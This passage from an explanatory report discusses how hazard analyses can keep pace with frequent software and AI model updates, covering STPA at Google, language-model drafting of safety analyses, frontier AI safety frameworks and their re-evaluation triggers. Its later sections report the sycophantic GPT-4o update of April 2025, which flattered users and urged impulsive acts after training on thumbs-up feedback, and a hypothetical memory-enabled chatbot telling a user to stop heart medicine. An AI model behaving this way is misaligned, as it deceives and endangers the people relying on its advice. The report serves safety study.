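However, the pipeline starts after the hazard analysis. Zeller assumes people have already identified the hazards, assessed the risks and written the safety requirements by hand. He suggests simulation could eventually help with that work too. For a factory robot, the simulation would have to cover the robot's movements, the surrounding plant, the people nearby and the effects of failures on them. He also leaves fully automated change impact analysis to future research.

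The paper describes how the pipeline should work but reports no trial of the whole pipeline, so it doesn't measure how much time the pipeline would save. A company would also have to show that the tools were reliable wherever nobody reviewed their output.

Codethink, a British software company, says its RAFIA process makes hazard analysis, using STPA, part of a repeating cycle of analysis and testing. This could uncover new hazards that Zeller's pipeline would miss, but Codethink's description of its own process is not evidence that it does.

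### What a review of automated driving found

Carmakers have strong reasons to want this kind of automation, because they now send software updates to cars over the air. In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) reviewed automated-driving research on combining DevOps with safety work, which they call *DevSafeOps*. Nouri and one co-author work at Volvo Cars.

The researchers searched three literature databases and Google Scholar for work that mentioned safety, automated driving, and DevOps or its machine-learning counterpart, MLOps. The work also had to mention a car safety standard, either ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, or ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Nouri screened the results, and a second researcher checked everything he included and a sample of what he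 rejected. They also followed references and accepted some work without peer review because there was so little research.

The paper reports 319 extracted studies but has only about 110 references, including standards and company reports, so most of the 319 probably contributed little or nothing to the findings.

They grouped the difficulties into 11 clusters: the separation of safety work from software work, changing requirements, safety analysis methods, software architecture, testing, operation, safety argumentation, certification, change impact analysis, tools, and conflicts between safety and cybersecurity. Four of these bear most directly on keeping hazard analysis current:

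| Cluster | Difficulty | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis methods | Experts run STPA, FMEA and fault trees by hand and separately, so the results may disagree or go out of date | A shared model that takes in field data; drafting by language models |
| Operation | Vehicles meet situations that nobody anticipated | Monitoring in use; automatic incident reports |
| Safety argumentation | An update or a new driving area can invalidate the safety case | Safety cases in modules, revised with each release |
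| Change impact analysis | A software change can affect the safety of the whole vehicle | Trace links; automated checks |

Munk and Schweizer wrote in an earlier paper that updating a safety case for a single bug fix may take up to two weeks. Updating it for a new feature would take longer. The robotaxi company AutoX says efficient testing allowed it to update its software within two days. A company with both timelines could release a fix up to 12 days before finishing the safety case update, or it could hold the fix back and leave the bug in vehicles on the road.

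Dividing the safety case into modules could reduce this work. Each component gets a *safety contract*, which states what the component guarantees and what it needs from the others. Jaradat and Salameh, in *A Safety-Centric Change Management Framework by Tailoring Agile and V-Model Processes*, propose combining such contracts with agile development. If a change keeps to the contract, the team may not have to revisit the rest of the safety case.

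In the earlier fire alarm example, processing and siren startup take three of the ten seconds allowed, so the contract for the code that reads the detectors could allow it at most seven. Three high readings take six seconds with 100 detectors but 12 with 200, so an automated check would reject the combination of three readings and 200 detectors, even if different teams had made the two changes. But the check covers only the properties that someone thought to include in the contract.

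Nouri and colleagues found no publication that questioned any of the difficulties or remedies, probably more because there has been little testing than because the remedies work well.

They also read the voluntary safety reports that companies developing automated vehicles had published through the US road safety regulator. Most of the reports dealt with testing and contained little about requirements or safety analysis. Kodiak, for instance, described comparing each week's latest build with its current stable version, and replacing the stable version if the new one was significantly safer. Torc described how it gradually extended the conditions in which its vehicles could drive, but not how this affected its safety requirements. These companies may do more analysis than they publish, but outsiders can't tell whether that analysis keeps up with the weekly tests.

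In the thesis *Accelerating the Design Phase*, which includes the review, Nouri (2024) concluded that methods for quickly updating design-phase work were "underexplored". Hazard analysis is part of that phase.

### Hazards discovered on the road

Nothing had to change to cause one of the best-documented robotaxi accidents, so even a perfect search through the trace links would not have started beforehand. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and pushed her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Nouri's summary of the investigation, the robotaxi had detected both the car and the pedestrian and predicted that they might collide, but it had not predicted that either would enter its lane. It ran over the pedestrian and slowed down. Its software then wrongly placed her at the side of the vehicle, and it moved forward again, dragging her.

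The system followed its design, but the design was inadequate for the situation, which is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 addresses. The investigators attributed the accident to neither a hardware nor a software failure. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation.

An STPA analyst could describe the unsafe control action as "the vehicle moves off after a collision while a person is underneath it". Asking when moving off would be dangerous might have revealed this before the accident, though the question is easier to think of afterward. Once a company knows about such a hazard, it can add it to the hazard log, write a requirement and test every later version against that requirement in simulation.

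Companies would prefer to learn this from near misses. Nouri and colleagues describe vehicles that record data automatically when a human intervenes, when sensor readings conflict or when the software encounters something unlike its training data. In *shadow mode*, new software receives the vehicle's sensor data and plans what to do without controlling the vehicle. Engineers then study where its plans differ from what happened. This is safer than a trial release, but it cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the new software's driving.

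Field monitoring is also slow to reveal rare hazards. If a dangerous situation occurs once in ten million miles and a fleet drives 100,000 miles a week, the company will wait 100 weeks on average to see it. With weekly software releases, each version has only about a 1 per cent chance of encountering the situation before it is replaced.

A week without incidents is weak evidence that a version is safe. If a hazard does not appear in 100,000 miles, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that it occurs less often than about once every 33,000 miles. The company can combine the mileage of several versions to get a better estimate, but first it must establish that none of the changes between them affected the hazard.

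## Making the analysis cheaper: Google's STPA work and drafting by language models, 2021–2026

A team can use trace links and monitoring to identify which part of a hazard analysis to redo, but it still has to redo that part. If that takes months, the team cannot keep up with weekly changes unless it can reuse most of the previous analysis. Engineers at Google have tried to reduce the work by analysing only the most promising part of a system. Other groups have used language models to write the first draft.

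### A five-month pilot

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, first used STPA in 2020, as Klein, Holthaus and Barroso recount in *STPA for Software Systems* (2025). They count lost revenue and lost trust as losses, as well as injury.

Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas of MIT described an early pilot in *STPA at Google* (2021). Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Had they done the analysis in advance, it "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", according to a passage quoted in Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Mylius describes the subject only as service reliability and does not explain how anyone matched the defects to the incidents. The judgement was also made after the incidents, when it is easier to recognise which defects caused them.

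Mylius cites the pilot as evidence that STPA does not need a huge investment. That is fair for a one-off analysis, but five months is a long time for a product that changes every week. If "part-time" meant half-time, the two engineers spent about 870 hours on the pilot, and a team with weekly releases would have shipped about 21 versions over those five months. Working the same hours afterwards, the engineers could have kept the analysis current only if each release made less than about 5 per cent of it obsolete, assuming that rewriting a part takes as long as writing it did. Mylius expects much of an STPA to be reusable, because the control structure shows which commands a change affects, but offers no measurements.

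Google's article *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024) describes an outage in 2021 that shows why some hazards leave time for a slow analysis. A program called the quota rightsizer monitored how much computing capacity each service used and reduced quotas that seemed too high. The program worked as designed throughout, but it received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a new quota below what the service needed. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

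The system was in a hazardous state for weeks before the loss, so an analysis that lagged by a week or two could still have prevented it. A team cannot rely on this, because it does not know in advance how long a hazardous state will last before a loss occurs.

By the time the article appeared, Google described the effort as "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and said its engineers had found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to a loss.

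### Seven flaws in 26 hours

The programme's best-documented result concerns a planned system for showing road closures on Google Maps. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus presented the result in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* at an MIT workshop in March 2026. The system would receive a list of closures from an outside supplier, compare it with the previous list and send the differences to Google Maps. Reviewers had already approved the design when Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA on it.

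One of the flaws they found appears over three successive lists:

| List from the supplier | Difference from the previous list | Closures shown on Google Maps |
|---|---|---|
| I-95, 14th Street | Starting point | I-95, 14th Street |
| I-95, 14th Street, 25th Street | Add 25th Street | I-95, 14th Street, because the command to add 25th Street fails |
| 14th Street, 25th Street | Remove I-95 | 14th Street |

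Because 25th Street is on both the second and third lists, the program never tries again to add the closure, and Google Maps keeps sending drivers down a closed street. In STPA's terms, the program's process model is wrong because it treats the previous list as identical to what is on the map. The engineers changed the design so that the program also receives the closures actually on the map.

The first session uncovered three flaws, and the developers asked for another. They eventually found seven, in 26 engineer-hours according to Thomas and colleagues. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says it took about 27 hours across five engineers, including fixing the flaws. The fixes took little work because nobody had written the code yet, so the engineers only had to revise the design document. Thomas and colleagues estimate that finding the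 flaws later, in testing or after launch, would have required weeks or months of work.

Five engineers can fit 27 hours into one week, but they covered only about 20 per cent of the control structure. At the same rate, a complete analysis would take about 135 hours. Klein says Google's engineers rarely complete an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first fifth. In the same episode, his colleague Jeffrey Snover contrasts this with the original MIT approach, which is meant for nuclear plants and aircraft carriers and requires engineers to solve every problem.

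Stopping early makes sense for a company that wants to find the most flaws per hour of work. It is harder to justify in a safety case, since the engineers have not shown that the other 80 per cent is less dangerous. It also makes the analysis harder to update, because a later change may affect a part that nobody has analysed.

The workshop slides cover how to do a new analysis but not how to update an old one. Their main exercise, on *rollback*, is still useful for teams that release often. In a rollback, engineers return a service to its previous version after a bad release. Thomas and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. For instance, the previous version may have a security flaw or may not work with the database's current structure. Klein and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which a new version stops using a supporting service, so engineers switch that service off and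 the old version can no longer start. A team that relies on rollback to make weekly releases safe therefore has to check for each release that rollback still works.

Thomas and colleagues also say, in praise of STPA, that it has several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. This implies that the flaws were still there when the outages happened.

### Hours of work and weeks on the calendar

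An analysis can take months to finish even when it needs only a few days of work. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes the analysis of a programme for choosing training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week for about four months, or roughly 50 person-hours. Working full-time, the three people could have put in those hours in a little over two days. The delay came almost entirely from scheduling, so meeting for longer each week would have helped more than a faster method.

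Google also needs more people who can do the work. It has trained staff in STPA since 2021, beginning with a class of 40. Holthaus describes the early difficulties in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. In one early workshop on control structures, each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful feedback. Only about half the people who registered for the first three-day course attended. Most people who attended a workshop enjoyed it but did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google's trainers then began making short videos with homework, so that participants would have started their own analysis by the end.

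Klein and Barroso say in *STPA for Software Workshop* that Barroso has spent five years applying STPA and other system-safety methods. The programme still seems to depend on a small group of experts, which would make it difficult to analyse every important change at a company of Google's size.

According to Holthaus, a typical control structure for a Google system has only 10 to 15 boxes, and engineers can do a useful analysis with fewer. This is a reason for optimism about the effort required, because a person who knows the system can check a diagram of that size in a meeting, even if the list of unsafe control actions behind it is much longer.

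### Drafts by language models

Much of the remaining work is writing, so language models are an obvious candidate for it. Some vendors and consultants promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 per cent, though researchers have generally made more modest claims.

Nouri and colleagues, who wrote the DevSafeOps review, built a prototype in which several language-model agents draft the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) that carmakers carry out under ISO 26262. They published two papers on this work in 2024. In a HARA, engineers list hazardous events and grade each by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could avoid the harm. The grades determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

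In his thesis that year, Nouri claimed only that the prototype had the potential to speed up the design phase. *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026) extends the use of language models to code and monitoring, with safeguards where engineers would do less. Neither thesis's main conclusions include a figure for hazards missed or time saved. In both, Nouri also proposes adapting STPA so that several companies can share the analysis of one vehicle. Sharing could let them finish the analysis sooner, even if it took as many hours of work.

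General-purpose chatbots have done less well without help. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out complete assessments using STPA and another systems-based method, FRAM. Both chatbots' analyses had weaknesses, though ChatGPT generally gave more comprehensive answers and followed the instructions better. Fraunhofer IKS warns in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* that a single request for a list of hazards often yields inconsistently structured results that are hard to trace.

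Later work therefore divides the task between language models and people. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, offer free software in which language models help complete an STPA and maintain its links. The position paper *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes a partly automated STPA in which people oversee the critical steps.

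*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives the model less freedom to leave things out. The model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates four slots for every command, one for each kind of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The door lock described earlier, with one command, would get four slots, and a system with ten controllers that each issue three commands would get 120.

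This prevents the model from skipping a case such as a late command. But if the model leaves the command itself out of the control structure, the program creates no slots for it. The tool's output also stops at unsafe control actions and the constraints that follow from them, so it lacks the loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. When the door lock gained automatic opening by phone, only its scenarios changed, so a tool of this kind could have reported the old analysis as current.

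With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. None of the paper's four main findings compares these lists with an expert's, so the counts do not show how many hazards the models missed or invented. The closest thing to a test of omissions used the tool's own design. Tetteh and colleagues had written 21 principles for how such a tool should analyse a system and eight for how people should govern it. They then checked how many of these the models would recover by analysing the tool:

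| Models | Analysis principles recovered | Governance principles recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| A weaker pair | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The choice of model clearly matters, so the 2025 results for ChatGPT and Gemini may understate what newer models can do. But a program scored the output by searching for particular wording. This can show that a model mentioned a principle, but not that its analysis was right. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

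### Can people check a fluent draft?

The most sceptical assessment is *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center. They looked for evidence that language models can help write or criticise safety cases and found 14 works, eight of which described a test of whether the idea was effective.

Some tests asked a model about the notation used in safety cases, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. In one of these, researchers asked a model to find weaknesses in 58 claims from a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully identified more than half of the known weaknesses. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples in such tests predate the end of the models' training, so a model may have repeated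 what it had seen. Most were also small academic examples, far simpler than a real certification project. Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies had not shown that the approach works.

Their objection to relying on human review applies equally to hazard analysis. Supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and nobody knows how well people supervise. They argue that thinking is the hard part of safety work, and that automation may make it both harder to do properly and more tempting to skip. If the model mainly saves typing, the benefit may be too small to justify the risk.

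They give an example of a convincing wrong answer. Someone searched Google for safety cases for "PES", presumably meaning programmable electronic systems, the subject of IEC 61508. The AI summary gave an orderly description of a safety case for personal protective equipment, such as masks and gloves. An engineer would notice this mistake at once, but a missing row in a table of 120 is much harder to notice because all the rows present may be correct.

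Mylius replies that a structured method makes the checking easier. STPA divides the analysis into small tasks and records how each result follows from the previous one. A reviewer can therefore check one step at a time, such as whether a particular command, given too late, would lead to a particular hazard. Mylius also expects newer reasoning models to be more reliable.

This is a good answer for errors within a row and, if a program creates the slots, for missing rows. It is weaker for the control structure, where an omission removes every row that depends on it. People who know the system should probably draw or closely check the control structure's 10 to 15 boxes, and the model should draft the rows. Loss scenarios fall in between, because the checklist of causes is general but the slipped magnet or drained battery is specific to the product.

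A company could measure how well its reviewers do by deleting ten known hazards from a draft, inserting ten false ones, and counting how many of each a reviewer catches. Graydon and Lehman call for experiments on human performance, and also suggest testing against a cheaper alternative, giving people a checklist of the patterns a model would use. Klein describes STPA as a "question-prompting engine", which suggests that some of its value already comes from prompting people in this way.

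### When faster drafting shortens the lag

Whether a language model reduces analysis lag depends on how much human work each analysis still needs after the model drafts it. Suppose a team makes five safety-relevant changes a week, and an analyst spends four hours drafting and two hours reviewing the analysis of each one. With 32 hours a week for this work, the team can finish 5.33 analyses a week, and the queueing model used earlier gives an average lag of three weeks.

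Now suppose a model writes the drafts in negligible time. These figures are again invented:

| Human time per change | Analyses per week | Lag at 5 changes a week | Lag at 10 changes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours drafting, 2 hours review | 5.33 | 3 weeks | Grows without limit |
| 2 hours review | 16 | About half a working day | Under one working day |
| 4 hours review | 8 | Under two working days | Grows without limit |
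| 6 hours review | 5.33 | 3 weeks | Grows without limit |

In the second row, the model removes two-thirds of the work and nearly all of the lag. But an analyst who did not write the draft may need longer to review it, because drafting was also how the analyst came to understand the change. If review grows to six hours, the team gains nothing. Even at four hours, the improvement disappears if the team also uses language models to write code and doubles its rate of change.

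The table assumes that the same people can draft and review. Where a safety standard forbids this, the company needs a separate reviewer, and each change waits in two queues. Suppose the analysts can draft six analyses a week and the reviewer can check 5.33. A change then waits an average of one week for the draft and three weeks for the review. If a language model made drafting instant, the total would fall from four weeks to three. Doubling the reviewer's hours instead would cut it to about 1.2 weeks.

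The company can also give the reviewer less to read. Checking 183 unsafe control actions at five minutes each takes about 15 hours, so five changes a week take about 76 hours. If each change affects only ten of them and the reviewer reads only those, the weekly total falls to about four hours.

A reviewer has to know which rows have changed, which is difficult when a model rewrites the whole analysis each week. Tetteh and colleagues encountered this problem when comparing drafts from different models. Their first comparison showed total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. They then matched items by the share of words in common, accepting a match above 0.4. "Controller keeps latch released after door closes" and "latch stays open once door shut" would not match by this measure, because they share only two of nine distinct words, or 0.22, ignoring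 minor words. Word matching found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than a method that matches by meaning for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints.

A reviewer comparing this week's draft with last week's could therefore find dozens of changes that affected only the wording. Fixing the model's version and random seed, as Tetteh and colleagues do, makes a run repeatable if the input stays the same, but in a weekly cycle the system description keeps changing. A team would do better to keep approved rows word for word and have the model propose edits to individual rows, each linked to the change that prompted it.

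## AI labs before 2026: hazard lists and triggers for re-evaluation

The language models that can draft a hazard analysis also change often and can cause harm. In 2022, OpenAI published an early attempt to analyse a language model using safety engineering methods. It covered Codex, a model trained to write code, which programmers could use through the Copilot assistant or connect to their own software. From 2023, AI developers also published rules for when they would reassess a model, but these rules covered far fewer hazards than the Codex analysis.

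### A hazard analysis for Codex

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) began by testing Codex's abilities, because nobody had a specification of what it was supposed to do, as an engineer would for a relief valve. Codex could usually keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It could not write correct code for processes that run at the same time. They used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was.

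The hazard analysis covered six areas: the model's uses, its alignment (whether it does what the user intends), product design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. The hazards listed include programmers no longer checking the model's code, breaches of export controls and job losses.

Standard severity scales did not cover many of these harms, so Khlaaf and colleagues defined four losses for language models in general: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. Their examples include models that, in a therapy setting, encourage suicide or affirm a user's violent behaviour.

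The researchers rated each hazard from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) for severity and from A (frequent) to E (improbable) for probability. They published three sample entries:

| Hazard | Initial rating | Main controls | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses Codex to help build a dangerous system, such as a weapon | 1E | Limits on how much code a user can request | 3E |
| Codex writes code that disadvantages some groups of people | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, more carefully chosen data | 2C |
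| Codex adds further defects to code that already has bugs | 2B | Code-analysis tools, further training | 2C |

A rating of 2B meant that the company had to stop operations and fix the problem immediately. At 2C, senior managers could decide to accept the risk. The controls therefore had to lower the probability by only one grade to make a release possible. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that how much effect each control had was still an open question.

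The first entry was the most likely to go out of date. The researchers rated the hazard improbable because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code, and that reason would no longer hold once a later model could write larger programs. They recommended continuous evaluation for this entry but did not specify how often or after which changes.

### A shorter list of severe risks

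A *frontier safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic (2023) published one in September of that year, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

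Under such a framework, the developer chooses a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and sets a *capability threshold* for each. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below this threshold, it must strengthen its protections against misuse and theft of the model.

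The labs' frameworks listed few risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's framework had seven thresholds in four areas, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Neither framework set thresholds for bugs, bias or careless reliance on generated code, which were all on the Codex hazard list. The companies dealt with such problems through usage policies, training and other tests, but the frameworks set no dates for reviewing these hazards.

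The labs continued some open-ended searching for hazards. OpenAI told its preparedness team to look for "unknown unknowns" and to report to the company's leaders every month. By 2025, Anthropic required its evaluators to make a compelling case that they had not overlooked any way for a model to cause substantial risk. Both searches were for catastrophes, which excluded hazards that might kill one user at a time.

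The labs concentrate on catastrophes because, they argue, safety staff have limited time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic argues that this focus lets it apply the strictest safeguards to the most dangerous models and allow more flexibility elsewhere.

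To test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, evaluators need specialists and often a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month. A company that updated its model weekly would release about four versions in that time, so it could not assess them all this way.

The Dronology team also addressed only some of its hazards at first, but it had listed them all before choosing. A lab that starts with a few risk areas needs a similar record of the remaining hazards to know which ones nobody is handling.

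The choice of risk areas was also disputed. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's new criteria required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. The company said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raised needed a response from society. It said it would continue to ban political campaigning with its products and to investigate influence operations.

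The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society could not cope with a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests, which was the worst case in OpenAI's earlier framework. He argued that a company should track such a risk long before it becomes a problem. This is a strong objection to dropping persuasion tests altogether, because without them OpenAI may not notice when persuasion begins to meet its criteria.

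### When a lab had to test again

A *re-evaluation trigger* is a rule that requires a developer to reassess risk after a specified change or amount of time. The early frameworks mostly relied on *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. For example, if a company trains a new model with 1.5 times as much computing power and a method that gets twice as much out of each calculation, effective compute triples.

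Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and the Anthropic and OpenAI policies set these triggers:

| Framework | Growth in effective compute | Elapsed time | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | – |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | No fixed period | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times (an aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) | – |
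| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed number | No fixed period | Any new or changed deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold without adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4 times | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | A decision by the officer responsible for the policy |

The labs have since revised their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for periodic risk reports, and OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework*.

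In the example above, OpenAI's 2023 rule would have required new tests because effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could have waited until three months had passed.

Anthropic chose to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute to leave a margin for error. It designed the tests to trigger a warning when a model was still about a sixfold increase away from becoming dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the warning would therefore still need a further increase of about 1.5-fold after the next test was due to reach the dangerous level. Training could continue within that margin while the evaluators worked.

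This calculation assumes that abilities grow fairly predictably with effective compute. OpenAI said in a statement for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit that it had avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because abilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale. Developers can also improve a finished model by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on selected examples) or giving it better tools. The time limits were meant to catch these gradual improvements.

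In October 2024, Anthropic extended its time limit for re-evaluation from three months to six. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, it had found that the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. The post describes the new commitment as weaker. Both points are reasonable, because a rushed test every three months may reveal less than a careful one every six, but the longer interval leaves improvements unexamined for longer.

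An improvement made just after one assessment could be in use for six months before the next was due, and that assessment might take another month. Weekly releases would add up to about 30 versions in those seven months. Anthropic ran a preliminary check on new models, but if a model was not "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, its policy was that "no further testing is necessary".

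OpenAI moved away from fixed numbers in 2025. Its new rule covered every frontier model it planned to release, major new agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. It also covered significant new features if they meant the existing safety reports no longer reasonably applied. An internal Safety Advisory Group decided unclear cases.

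This is closer to SafeScrum's change impact analysis, because it starts with what a change might do rather than how much computing power went into it. It also has the same weakness as letting a developer decide which changes are "simple", because someone has to suspect that an update has made the model much more capable before the company runs the tests that would confirm it.

### A memory feature that sets off no trigger

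Suppose a lab gives its chatbot a memory of facts from earlier conversations two weeks after a full assessment. The model is the same, so effective compute has not grown. None of the time limits has expired. OpenAI's 2025 rule covers significant new features only if they might bring the product to a threshold for biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. Remembering a user's conversations seems unlikely to do that.

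The feature can still create a hazard. In January, a user tells the chatbot that her doctor never listens. In March, she asks whether she can stop taking a heart medicine that makes her tired. Without the memory, the chatbot tells her to ask her doctor. If it has her January complaint and was trained to please its users, it might tell her to trust her own judgement.

Testing one conversation at a time would miss this. To catch it, the lab would need to add the memory to its description of the system and check which kinds of advice the memory could affect, just as the door lock's analyst had to recheck the latch after the phone feature was added. The same applies to a new tool or a change in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives the model before each conversation. An instruction to be more supportive takes a minute to write and can affect every user the same day.

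### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real update soon showed that a change far below the catastrophic thresholds could still be dangerous. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

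OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributed the problem to an overemphasis on short-term feedback from users. The developer Simon Willison had called the first account "relatively thin". Willison (2025) compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good report on a service outage.

The update was the latest in a series. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since releasing the model in May 2024. For each, the company trained the model further by having it write answers, scoring them with several *reward signals*, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measured qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

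For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

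### Why the tests did not stop it

In the fire alarm example, two changes passed separate checks but failed in combination. OpenAI did test the combined model, and its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, but none of its pre-release tests checked for sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance on chatbots and how chatbots mirror their users, but had not made this work part of the release process.

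OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. A sycophantic model would be expected to do well on the test, which therefore had the same fault as the training signal.

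Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable test results. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Sycophancy could not easily block a release under OpenAI's rules at the time. The safety tests that could block one mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination (inventing false information) and deception mainly to track progress. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it that could block a launch.

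The frontier framework would probably not have helped either. OpenAI had removed persuasion from it nine days before the update, but the persuasion tests had mostly measured whether a model could change people's minds. A sycophantic model can do harm by agreeing with what people already believe.

A severity threshold based on thousands of victims can miss harm that accumulates across separate conversations. Suppose an update seriously harms one in every million users each week. With 500 million users, that is 500 people a week, or 2,000 after four weeks. A company that considers one conversation at a time would classify the harm as minor compared with a biological attack, and might never add up the cases.

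### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored it over the next two days. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday, it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some people had used the update for up to five days.

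The rapid response limited the harm, but the Sunday night repair also changed the behaviour of a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI does not describe how it tested the new prompt. An emergency repair may have to go out before a full analysis is done. If so, someone should complete the analysis afterwards, even if the repair seems to have worked.

In its second account, OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

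- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to the impressions of expert testers.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

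OpenAI could check its new sycophancy tests by running them on both the withdrawn update and the version before it. If the results did not clearly distinguish the two, the tests would be unlikely to catch another sycophantic update.

The hazard analysis was out of date mainly because the controls on a known hazard had changed. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its main reward signal helped control that risk. If a hazard log had recorded this, anyone adding a competing signal would have had a reason to test for sycophancy. Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS.

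An assumption about how people used ChatGPT had also become outdated. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The hazard was not new to OpenAI, since three years before, the Codex researchers had listed a model that affirms violent behaviour in a therapy setting. Their analysis was for a code-writing product, so OpenAI would have needed to revisit it as ChatGPT's users turned to the model for advice.

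### Shorter tests and late documents

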